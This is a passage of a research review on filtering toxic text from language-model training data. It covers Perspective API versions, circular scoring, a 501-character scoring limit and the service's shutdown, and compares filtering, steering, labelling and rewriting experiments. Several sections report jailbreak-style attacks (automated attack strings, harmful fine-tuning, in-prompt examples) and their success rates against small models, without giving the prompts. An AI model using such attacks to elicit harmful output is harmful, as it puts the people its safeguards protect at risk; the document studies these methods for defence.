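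Rescoring only the continuations causes a subtler problem. Most researchers keep the 2020 labels that divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues updated the prompt labels too, the models' toxicity scores rose again, especially for toxic prompts. Regrouping the prompts can raise the average for both groups even if no continuation changes. Suppose two "toxic" prompts lead to toxic text 90% and 40% of the time, and one "non-toxic" prompt does so 20% of the time. The group averages are 65% and 20%. Moving the 40% prompt to the non-toxic group raises them to 90% and 30%.

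Comparisons between models are more reliable if the same version of Perspective scored all of them. DeepMind's main result meets this condition if Welbl and colleagues scored their standard and filtered models at about the same time. Their claim of a 6-fold improvement over GPT-2 with PPLM is less reliable, because the GPT-2 figures match those Gehman and colleagues published a year earlier, so an earlier version may have scored them. A change of version might also explain why DeepMind published two slightly different average scores for Gopher's unprompted text.

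A ranking made by scoring all the methods at once can still change later. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored six methods together, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others than it had before, and DAPT, the further training on non-toxic text that Gehman and colleagues had tried, looked better. If the DAPT model they scored was also trained on text that Perspective had selected, the result is mildly reassuring about filtering, because a gain that depended on mistakes specific to the 2020 version should have shrunk under a version with different mistakes. Both versions came from Jigsaw, though, and may share many mistakes.

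Retraining the API also changes how much text a filter removes. The average score of the prompts fell from 0.29 to 0.19 between the two versions, so a developer who copied DeepMind's cutoff of 0.2 in 2023 would probably have kept more text than DeepMind did. Retraining is less likely to explain why a cutoff of 0.5 removed so much more of Longpre and colleagues' corpus than of DeepMind's. If Longpre and colleagues used a later version, its lower scores should have led them to remove less.

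### How researchers used Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues sorted the 241 papers in their review by how each one mainly used Perspective.

| Main use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to compare other classifiers with | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Subject of a critique | 18 |

Each paper in the survey has only one label, so the survey does not show how many papers used Perspective for both filtering and evaluation. DeepMind's study did both but is counted as filtering. The datasets that Hartmann and colleagues list under filtering also include 1,983 comments in Austrian German and a set of Wikipedia arguments, neither of which is a corpus for pretraining a language model. Experiments like DeepMind's are probably a small part of the 29 papers in the filtering group.

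### The circularity argument

Hartmann and colleagues argue that using one tool at both ends hides its errors. For filtering, the argument runs as follows:

1. A developer scores a corpus with Perspective and drops whatever it flags.
2. Some of the dropped text is harmless. African American English, writing about gay and transgender people, and reclaimed slurs are more likely than other text to go this way.
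3. The model has fewer examples of that language to learn from, so it becomes worse at understanding and writing it.
4. Perspective grades the model. The grade contains no trace of the missing text, and the model gets credit for avoiding language that Perspective misreads.

They describe a similar loop for classifiers. Researchers train a classifier on labels from Perspective, test it against other labels from Perspective, and treat agreement as a sign of quality. In both cases, they write, the field's idea of toxicity narrows to whatever one system scores above a cutoff. They acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is qualitative, and they did not measure the size of the effect.

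To illustrate the possible size of the effect, suppose a model generates 10,000 continuations before filtering and 10,000 after, and the filter removes four fifths of what Perspective flags.

| Kind of text | Flagged by Perspective | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse that Perspective detects | Yes | 300 | 60 |
| Abuse that Perspective misses | No | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless text that Perspective misreads | Yes | 50 | 10 |

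Perspective's count falls by 80%, from 350 to 70, while the true amount of abuse falls by 60%, from 400 to 160. The filter works, but the score overstates its effect. An independent classifier that flagged everything in the first row, half of the second, and none of the harmless text would show a fall of 69%, from 350 to 110, which is closer to the truth but still too high.

The two errors need different checks. People who read a sample of low-scoring output will find the abuse that Perspective misses, but they will not notice that 40 harmless texts about, say, gay life are missing, because they can only rate what the model wrote. Finding that loss requires measuring how well the model predicts such text or counting how often the subject comes up in its output.

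DeepMind's study included both kinds of check, since it had people rate low-scoring texts and measured loss gaps for social groups and dialects. It therefore revealed errors that the Perspective score did not show. Using Perspective as both filter and judge also did not hide all its false positives, since the raters still found many after strong filtering. Some may have remained because a classifier can misread a model's short continuations in ways that it did not misread the training documents.

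Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no tool should be used both to label training data and to grade the models built from it. This rule is sensible for a study that reports only an automatic score, but using a different classifier does not guarantee independence. DeepMind's BERT classifier, for example, relied on Jigsaw's annotators, as Perspective did.

### A recent study that used one classifier for both

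In their 2025 study, Coalson and colleagues deliberately used the same classifier, Detoxify, to filter training data and to grade the resulting models. They wanted to compare their own method, IF-Guide, with filtering at its best. A filter that removes exactly what the grader scores as toxic should get a better grade than any other filter of the same strength. If IF-Guide still does better, the choice of classifier for the filter can't explain the result.

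The choice was fair for that purpose, but IF-Guide had a similar advantage. It estimates which words in the training data make a model more likely to write toxic text, then penalises the model for predicting them. The estimate requires examples of toxic and harmless text, and Coalson and colleagues used Detoxify to pick those too.

They then graded the same continuations with ToxiGen-RoBERTa, their second classifier, which targets implicit toxicity. The table shows how much the probability of toxicity fell for a one-billion-parameter model, compared with the same model without any remedy.

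| Method | Relied on Detoxify | Fall according to Detoxify | Fall according to ToxiGen-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list as a filter | No | 24% | 19% |
| Detoxify as a filter | Yes | 40% | 27% |
| IF-Guide | Yes | 89% | 59% |
| DPO (post-training on preferred answers) | No | 27% | 28% |
| RAD (steering the output with a reward model) | No | 77% | 51% |

Both methods that relied on Detoxify lost about a third of their measured gain under the second classifier. RAD and the word list, which didn't use Detoxify, also lost about a third and a fifth respectively, so part of the drop must come from what the second classifier measures rather than from circularity. Removing swearwords, for example, reduces stereotypes less than insults. The word list is the method most similar to the Detoxify filter, so the difference between their losses suggests that circularity has a modest effect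 here. RAD's reward model may have learned from data similar to Detoxify's, which would make RAD a poorer control.

The methods ranked in nearly the same order under both classifiers. IF-Guide came first and the word list last, while DPO and the Detoxify filter changed places with nearly equal results. The margins differed more between classifiers. When scored with Detoxify, the filtered model was 5.5 times as likely as the IF-Guide model to produce a toxic continuation in 25 tries. When scored with ToxiGen-RoBERTa, it was 1.8 times as likely.

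### The 501-character limit

Researchers at Cambridge found the limit by accident while studying song lyrics on a hacker forum. Talas and Hutchings, in *Hacker's Paradise* (2023), noticed that a post full of swearing had scored only 0.18. Its author had put a few polite lines above the lyrics, and without them the post scored 0.63. The researchers then put harmless text of various lengths in front of 120 posts. The scores fell as this text got longer, and once it reached 501 characters, every post got the same score regardless of what followed, even when the added text was only blank spaces.

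The service did not indicate the limit. It accepted texts of up to 20 kilobytes, and its response described the score as covering the whole text. Talas and Hutchings reported the limit to Google as a bug.

Their tests do not show that the limit existed in 2021. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Jigsaw's researchers introduced a new generation of Perspective that processed text character by character. A character limit would fit that design, so it may have been added after DeepMind filtered C4.

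If the limit did apply and DeepMind sent whole documents, the score would have covered about a quarter of an average C4 document, which has very roughly 1,900 characters. A short abusive passage placed at random in a page of $L$ characters falls within the scored part with a probability of about

$$\frac{501}{L}$$

This is 25% for a 2,000-character page and 5% for a 10,000-character page. The filter would have missed most abuse in long pages, and a filter that covered the whole text might have reduced toxicity more than DeepMind's did. Scoring only the opening would be another reason why cutoffs far below 0.5 kept helping. A slightly rude opening is a sign of worse text further down, so a strict cutoff would remove some abuse that Perspective never processed.

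The limit would have had little effect on the scores. A continuation of 20 tokens has around 90 characters and one of 100 tokens has around 450, so nearly all of the output would have fitted within the limit.

Splitting documents into pieces helps only if each piece fits within the limit. Prabhumoye and colleagues scored 2,000-token samples of roughly 9,000 characters each. If the limit was in force at the time, Perspective processed about 6% of each sample.

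### The shutdown and the archive

Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to the Perspective API in February 2026 and will end the service on December 31, 2026. It attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers no direct help with moving to another. After that date, nobody will be able to use the API to score a new model or to check an old score by resubmitting the text.

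Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues sent Perspective the texts of 77 public datasets and saved the scores it returned for 5.9 million of 6.2 million records. Most failures were in languages the service does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The archive holds six scores for each text, including toxicity, insult and threat, along with the time of the request. It leaves out the texts, so researchers have to get them from the original datasets, and some social media posts may have disappeared.

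The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, which now has Perspective scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. But they cannot use the archive to regrade the 2021 experiment, because the archive's scores come from the 2026 version and its list of datasets includes neither C4 nor the output of DeepMind's filtered models.

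### What researchers use instead

Some researchers had already moved to classifiers that they could download and run themselves. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) used RealToxicityPrompts to test a way of steering a model's internal activations. They graded the output with an open classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model from the same family as BERT. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) also graded continuations of these prompts with a RoBERTa classifier, which they describe as common practice.

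A downloaded classifier stays the same until its user replaces it, which prevents silent retraining, but it can still be biased. Eshraghi and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers have known biases against text with identity terms, and they treat the scores as a way to compare methods, not as the truth about any one output. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it also reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, as quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent and may be biased against vulnerable minorities.

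Other replacements for Perspective also have weaknesses. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it, just as Jigsaw could. Guard models such as Llama Guard take a written policy as part of their input, so researchers can define what counts as harmful, but two researchers with different policies will get different scores from the same model. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with calibrated scores.

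The new scores also use a different measure. Fereidouni and colleagues report the share of all continuations that the classifier flags, while the 2021 studies reported the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. Their best method lowered the share from 6.52% to 0.48% for Google's Gemma-3. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless text in 200 would produce about that share even if none of the continuations were toxic.

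## Later experiments that trained models with and without toxic text

Several groups besides DeepMind have trained language models with and without toxic text. They consistently found that a model trained on less toxic text generates less of it, at least before post-training. Their results are less clear on whether filtering still helps after a developer has also post-trained the model to behave well. DeepMind did not post-train its models.

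### Other filters also lowered toxicity

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, filtered web text at the AI company Cohere without a toxicity classifier. They wrote "trigger phrases" that state views they wanted to remove, such as "Black people are inferior to white people." A language model with 1.5 billion parameters then calculated how likely each phrase was to follow the opening of each document. If a phrase was likely to follow, the document probably expressed a similar view.

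The published scores make sense only as averages per token, so the score of a document $d$ is probably

$$s(d) = \max_t \frac{1}{|t|} \ln p(t \mid d)$$

where $t$ is a trigger phrase and $|t|$ its length in tokens. Ngo and colleagues removed documents that scored above −4.0, which means that the loss on at least one phrase was below 4. They applied this filter after a word blocklist, and it removed 3.7% of the data.

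Eleven Cohere employees read a sample and judged 9.43% of the documents marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.66% of the others. Another 5.86% of the marked documents explained or opposed hateful views, compared with 0.80% of the others. The method has trouble with such documents because an essay against racism also makes a racist slogan more likely to follow. Most of the marked documents (83%) were harmless, such as a newspaper's request that readers keep their comments civil.

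Most of the text that this filter removed had low Perspective scores, and Ngo and colleagues used Perspective only to grade the models' output. Their experiment is therefore a useful check on DeepMind's. They trained models with 355 million parameters and tested them on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Training text | Maximum toxicity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.93 | 68.0% |
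| Word blocklist | 0.88 | 62.2% |
| Word blocklist and likelihood filter | 0.78 | 67.5% |
| Word blocklist, then further training on likelihood-filtered text | 0.80 | 61.9% |

Toxicity fell even though the grader had no part in choosing the data, so filtering can lower a Perspective score without copying Perspective's mistakes.

The LAMBADA column is harder to believe. Filtering with the blocklist apparently lowered the model's score by six points, and removing still more text restored nearly all of them. Ngo and colleagues conclude that the likelihood filter left better text, but this is unlikely because the filter removed so little. The blocklist model may just have come from a poor training run. The last row avoids this problem because it starts from the blocklist model, and toxicity still fell from 0.88 to 0.80.

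Ngo and colleagues also suggest that filtered models do worse on standard benchmarks partly because the benchmarks contain offensive text, but their own test counts against this. On a benchmark of news sentences, a small model trained on blocklist-filtered text had a perplexity 10% higher than one trained on unfiltered text. The difference was still 10% after they removed the sentences with blocklisted words from the benchmark.

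Longpre and colleagues stayed closer to DeepMind's design. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and used Perspective both to filter the training text and to grade the output. They started from C4 without its word blocklist and tried five toxicity cutoffs, all higher than DeepMind's. They also trained one model on text filtered with the blocklist and one on text filtered in reverse, which removed documents with toxicity scores below 0.06.

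| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Recognising toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes scores below 0.06) | 92.2% | 87.8 | 49.6 | 90.1 |
| None | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 | 88.9 |
| Perspective, 0.95 | 97.7% | 84.3 | 41.9 | 88.3 |
| Perspective, 0.9 | 94.9% | 81.1 | 40.3 | 88.1 |
| Perspective, 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3 | 34.8 | 87.5 |
| Perspective, 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2 | 30.0 | 87.3 |
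| Perspective, 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0 | 19.8 | 84.3 |
| Word blocklist | 78.6% | 74.7 | 31.8 | 87.3 |

(The last column averages the scores on four tests.)

These results cover ordinary cutoffs, which DeepMind did not try. A cutoff of 0.95, which removed only the text Perspective rated most likely to be toxic, had almost no effect. A cutoff of 0.7 lowered toxicity by about a sixth on both kinds of prompt, and only stricter filters produced larger reductions, as in DeepMind's study.

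The table also includes a direct test of C4's blocklist, which Gopher's results could not provide. The blocklist reduced toxicity by 12% on toxic prompts and 24% on non-toxic ones. Filtering with Perspective at a threshold of 0.5 removed a similar amount of data and did clearly better on toxic prompts, but only slightly better on non-toxic ones. Some of this advantage may come from using Perspective both to filter the data and to score the results.

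### Recognising toxic text

The last column of that table shows how well the models recognised offensive or hateful text. Longpre and colleagues tested this on datasets with their own labels instead of Perspective's scores. Recognition got worse as the filter got stricter. The inverse filter, which left a larger share of toxic text in the training data, gave the best result on all four tests.

The 0.3 cutoff hurt performance mostly on hard cases. The score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate, a collection of hate speech and harmless posts designed to fool classifiers.

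Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on each test's own training examples before measuring how well it detected toxic text, but this did not make up for what the filter had removed. DeepMind found a similar but modest loss when it built a toxicity classifier on its most strictly filtered model.

The smaller training set is a possible explanation, since Longpre and colleagues, like DeepMind, did not train a model on a random subset. Their experiments with the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, make this explanation less likely. Removing all the computer code, 19% of the Pile, raised the average recognition score by 0.2%, while using a toxicity filter to remove the same amount of text lowered it by 1.6%. Code is not a random sample of the Pile, but the comparison suggests that the kind of text removed mattered more than the amount.

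To gauge general ability, Longpre and colleagues measured question answering on topics unrelated to toxicity. The average score fell by 2.7% with the 0.3 cutoff and rose by 1.7% with the inverse filter, even though that filter also shrank the corpus. These changes are small and come from single training runs, but they are consistent with DeepMind's finding that low cutoffs remove a good deal of useful writing.

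Longpre and colleagues advise developers to protect a model's ability to recognise toxicity when pretraining it, and to deal with toxic output later. They did not test the second half of that advice, because none of their models went through post-training meant to reduce toxicity.

### Adding 4chan posts to make toxicity easier to suppress

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard tested the effect of adding toxic text to training data. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model design with about one billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They then trained other models of the same design with posts from the message board 4chan added, up to 25% of the total. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so every model had the same amount of clean text. They trained two models on each mixture.

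Their argument starts from how a model stores concepts. A model's internal state at each token is a list of numbers, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

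Each $v$ is a direction of length 1. Suppose a developer suppresses toxicity by subtracting $\alpha v_{\text{tox}}$ from the internal state. The strength of another concept $j$ changes by $\alpha\,|v_{\text{tox}} \cdot v_j|$, which is at most $\alpha E_{\text{tox}}$. With an entanglement of 0.8, reducing toxicity by one unit could change the strength of some unrelated concept by 0.8, and the model's writing would get worse. With a less entangled direction, the developer could suppress toxicity more strongly with less damage.

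In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others. Its entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of it. They infer that a model trained on C4, which contains little toxic text, might store toxicity in a direction shared with unrelated concepts.

For the real models, they instead measured how well a simple linear classifier could separate toxic from harmless text using the output of a single attention head. (Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and Olmo-1B has 384.) Training with 25% 4chan data raised the average accuracy by only about one percentage point, but it produced more heads with high accuracy, which are the ones a steering method would use. This is decent evidence that toxicity became more separable, but it does not establish lower entanglement, because a direction can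 separate toxic text well and still overlap with other concepts.

Li and colleagues tested whether later methods for reducing toxicity worked better on the models that had trained on 4chan. They used Perspective to score the models' output for 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts on a scale from 0 to 100, and also measured the models' loss on ordinary web text. One of the methods, steering, shifts the output of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the model generates text.

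| Later method | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
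| DPO (training on preferred answers) | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was much more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone when no later method was applied, but less toxic with each of the later methods.

The results for prompting, weak steering and DPO are the most persuasive, because each method harmed the two models about equally. Weak steering raised the loss of both by 0.03, but it lowered toxicity by 26 points in the 4chan model and by only 6 in the other.

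Strong steering, however, raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61 and the C4 model's by 0.28, the opposite of what lower entanglement should produce. The C4 model under strong steering and the 4chan model under medium steering had nearly the same toxicity (13.3 and 14.3) and loss (2.88 and 2.85), so at that level of toxicity the 4chan posts gave no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts. They did give one on ToxiGen, where the C4 model scored 19.8 and the 4chan model 8.2 at the same settings. But Li and colleagues had also fitted their classifiers on ToxiGen, so RealToxicityPrompts is probably the fairer test of steering.

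Perspective was the only scorer of toxicity, and no people rated the output. Changes to Perspective matter little if the researchers scored all the models at about the same time. Heavy steering is more of a problem, because it raises the model's perplexity from 14 to about 25 (a loss of 3.23), and text that makes less sense may contain fewer recognisable insults.

Li and colleagues also used automatically generated attack strings to try to make the models give harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attack worked on 46% of 200 requests with the C4 model and 38.5% with the 4chan model. That difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

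Developers can draw only limited conclusions from these results because of how much toxic text the experiments used. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more on Perspective, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training data. A corpus with 10% 4chan posts is far more toxic than either. The smallest share Li and colleagues tried, 5%, is closer to GPT-2's data, and at that level DPO still reached 19.9 instead of 29.7. But they never filtered C4 any further. Their experiment compares ordinary C4 with C4 plus 4chan posts, so it doesn't show whether removing the last 0.6% would affect post-training.

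### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can teach a model about abuse without training it on the original abusive text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite harmful web pages. One page, a caption for a postcard of a lynching, became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on educational web pages. Before training, they scored the text from 0 (safe) to 5, using classifiers built on judgments by OpenAI's GPT-4 models. They rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, and turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They then turned those dialogues into short essays on why such requests are wrong, and called these essays moral education.

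Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Before measuring it, they trained each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned the model on school mathematics problems. These problems are harmless, but almost any further training tends to weaken a model's refusals.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
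|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the result slightly worse, but every method that reintroduced harmful subjects in a new form improved it. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model never trained on unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

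That conclusion rests on a five-point gap between two models that each went through three stages of training, and a different random start could plausibly produce a gap of that size. The improvement from 43.8% to 20.0% is much harder to explain by chance, but it is better evidence that the added text helps than that filtering does harm. Refusal dialogues are close to the behaviour that the test measures, so a model trained on them during pretraining should do well.

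The test also differs from the ones DeepMind used because it measures whether a model complies with requests for help with things like fraud and hacking. A model can refuse all of these requests and still continue an insulting sentence with another insult. Filtering alone may therefore reduce toxic writing, as it did in every experiment that measured it directly, without making a model less likely to comply with harmful requests.

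### Why filtering works better for facts

In other research, filtering pretraining text has given strong and lasting protection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. With the stronger filter, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the removed subject fell from 43.2% to 34.7%, where guessing would score 25%. General ability did not decline. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the subject through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens.

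O'Brien and colleagues noticed that this conflicts with the results on toxicity. They suggest that some behaviour depends on precise knowledge, such as how to modify a virus, which appears in only a few documents, and that a model has no other way to learn it if those documents are removed. Other behaviour, such as toxicity or obeying harmful requests, is a propensity, meaning a tendency to respond in a certain way, and needs no special facts.

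A model can build an insult from words that occur on millions of harmless pages, so no filter can remove the words it needs. Consistent with this, even the DeepMind model trained without any document that scored above 0.05 for toxicity produced toxic text for 41% of toxic prompts.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous biological information if someone put it in the prompt. That person would need to have the information already, whereas half an offensive sentence is enough to prompt a filtered model to produce toxic text.

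To test their explanation, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on ordinary text and one on filtered text. In one attack they fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful requests with answers, and in another they only put examples of such answers in the prompt. The model trained on filtered text was slightly more resistant to fine-tuning but considerably more vulnerable to the examples in the prompt.

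The fine-tuning result is in the opposite direction to the five-point gap that Maini and colleagues measured after the mathematics problems. The tests differ, but the disagreement is another reason to treat the effect of filtering alone on obedience as close to zero. The models' weakness to examples in the prompt supports the idea that a propensity is easy to bring back. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the models are small, and they present the explanation as a hypothesis.

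Toxicity probably involves both knowledge and propensity. Rare slurs and coded phrases are a kind of knowledge, since a model can learn them only from text that contains them. A strict filter might permanently remove them without affecting contempt expressed in ordinary words. None of these studies separated knowledge from propensity.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Filters that drop whole documents remove a lot of harmless text along with the offensive parts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing single tokens. Their method changes the training loss to

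$$L = -\frac{\sum_i m_i \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is 0 for a token that a classifier flags and 1 for the rest. The flagged token stays in the document as context, but the model gets no practice at predicting it. In a stricter version, a placeholder also replaces the token, so the model never meets it at all.

Rathi and Radford tested this on medical knowledge rather than toxicity, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced ability in the related subject of biology less than removing documents did. Removing tokens could also reduce medical ability much further. With the stricter token filter, the largest model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document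 filtering.

The researchers then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with the stricter token filter refused medical questions about twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and it still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

So removing text does not necessarily make a model harder to correct later. Rathi and Radford doubt that this holds for toxicity, for a reason similar to O'Brien and colleagues'. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But toxic text mostly combines familiar words in hostile ways, and a model needs experience of such combinations to recognise them.

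Token filtering might reduce the harm that toxicity filters do to dialects and minority groups. A page in African American English with one reclaimed slur would lose only the slur. But it is unclear which tokens a filter should remove from an insult made of ordinary words. The closest experiment on toxicity is Coalson and colleagues' IF-Guide, which also works on single tokens. It reduced toxicity about twice as much as their document filter.

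### Labelling toxic text

Another way to keep toxic text is to mark it. The model learns what abuse looks like and also learns that it comes with a label, and the developer asks for text without the label. A formula from Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, shows why this could work. Let $f$ be the kind of source a text comes from, here either abusive or civil. An ordinary model has to guess $f$ from the text so far, $c$, so its probability for the next token $x$ is

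$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_f p(x \mid c, f)\, p(f \mid c)$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that an insult has a probability of 30% in abusive text and 0.1% in civil text. If there is a 1% chance that the source is abusive after a neutral prompt, the model gives the insult a probability of 0.4%. If a hateful prompt raises that chance to 90%, the insult's probability rises to 27%. If the developer can set $f$ to "civil", the probability is 0.1% after either prompt, because the model no longer has to infer the type of source from the prompt.

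A model rarely trains on a hateful opening with a civil continuation, so it may ignore a label calling for civil text when the prompt is hateful. Castillo and colleagues addressed this by joining segments from different documents, so that the earlier text was little help in predicting what came next. They also replaced the single label with 844 features of meaning, which they fed to the model through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. Their three-billion-parameter model resisted hostile prompts better than open models of similar size. They compared it with prompting and steering, but not directly with a toxicity filter.

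The results on toxicity are mixed. Li and colleagues tested two types of label proposed by Prabhumoye and colleagues, a numerical toxicity score and a sentence labelling the text as toxic or not. The labels lowered toxicity only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, but roughly halved it on ToxiGen, from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0. Both types of label raised the loss by more than 0.1. According to Castillo and colleagues, a 2023 study by Korbak and colleagues found that labelling segments by human preference reduced undesirable text while preserving most of a model's ability.

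Maini and colleagues put a special marker at random places in unsafe text. As the trained model writes, their system drops the half of the candidate continuations that seem most likely to lead to the marker. Together with the rewritten text, this lowered the attack success rate to about 8%. The rate was about 30% when they introduced the marker only during fine-tuning, so labels seem to protect the model better if it learns them early.

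### How much correction filtered models needed

The evidence from models that have not been post-trained favours filtering. Ngo et al., Longpre et al. and Li et al. all found, as DeepMind had, that models trained on less toxic text produced less toxic output.

Only Li and colleagues compared toxicity scores after post-training for models trained on different amounts of toxic text, and the models trained on more of it scored better. Without any correction, the model trained on C4 alone was less toxic than the 4chan model, but it needed more correction to reach the same score. To get toxicity down to 25, the C4 model needed weak steering and the 4chan model needed only a polite prompt. To reach 20, the C4 model needed medium steering and the 4chan model needed weak steering.

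In Maini and colleagues' results, the measured benefit of changing the pretraining data depended on when the models were tested. Right after pretraining, the ordinary model complied with 44% of harmful requests, and the model trained with rewritten text, refusals and markers complied with 11%. After safety training, both rates were low and similar, so a developer who tested only then would have seen no benefit from the changes. After training on the mathematics problems, the rates were far apart again. These figures are for all the changes combined, and Maini and colleagues give no score for filtering alone before post-training.

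With DeepMind's rejection method, the filtered model was less toxic than the unfiltered one, scoring 0.08 on toxic prompts against 0.31. Filtering probably helped here because rejection doesn't depend on what the model has learned about toxicity. It needs only one acceptable output in four attempts, and a filtered model produces acceptable outputs more often. Steering, prompting and DPO rely on the model's own concepts, so they may be less effective if the training text contained little abuse.

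All of these models are small and received much less post-training than commercial models do now. Developers commonly combine data filtering with safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexually explicit and other unwanted text before pretraining, then training a separate version for safety and merging what it learned into the final model.
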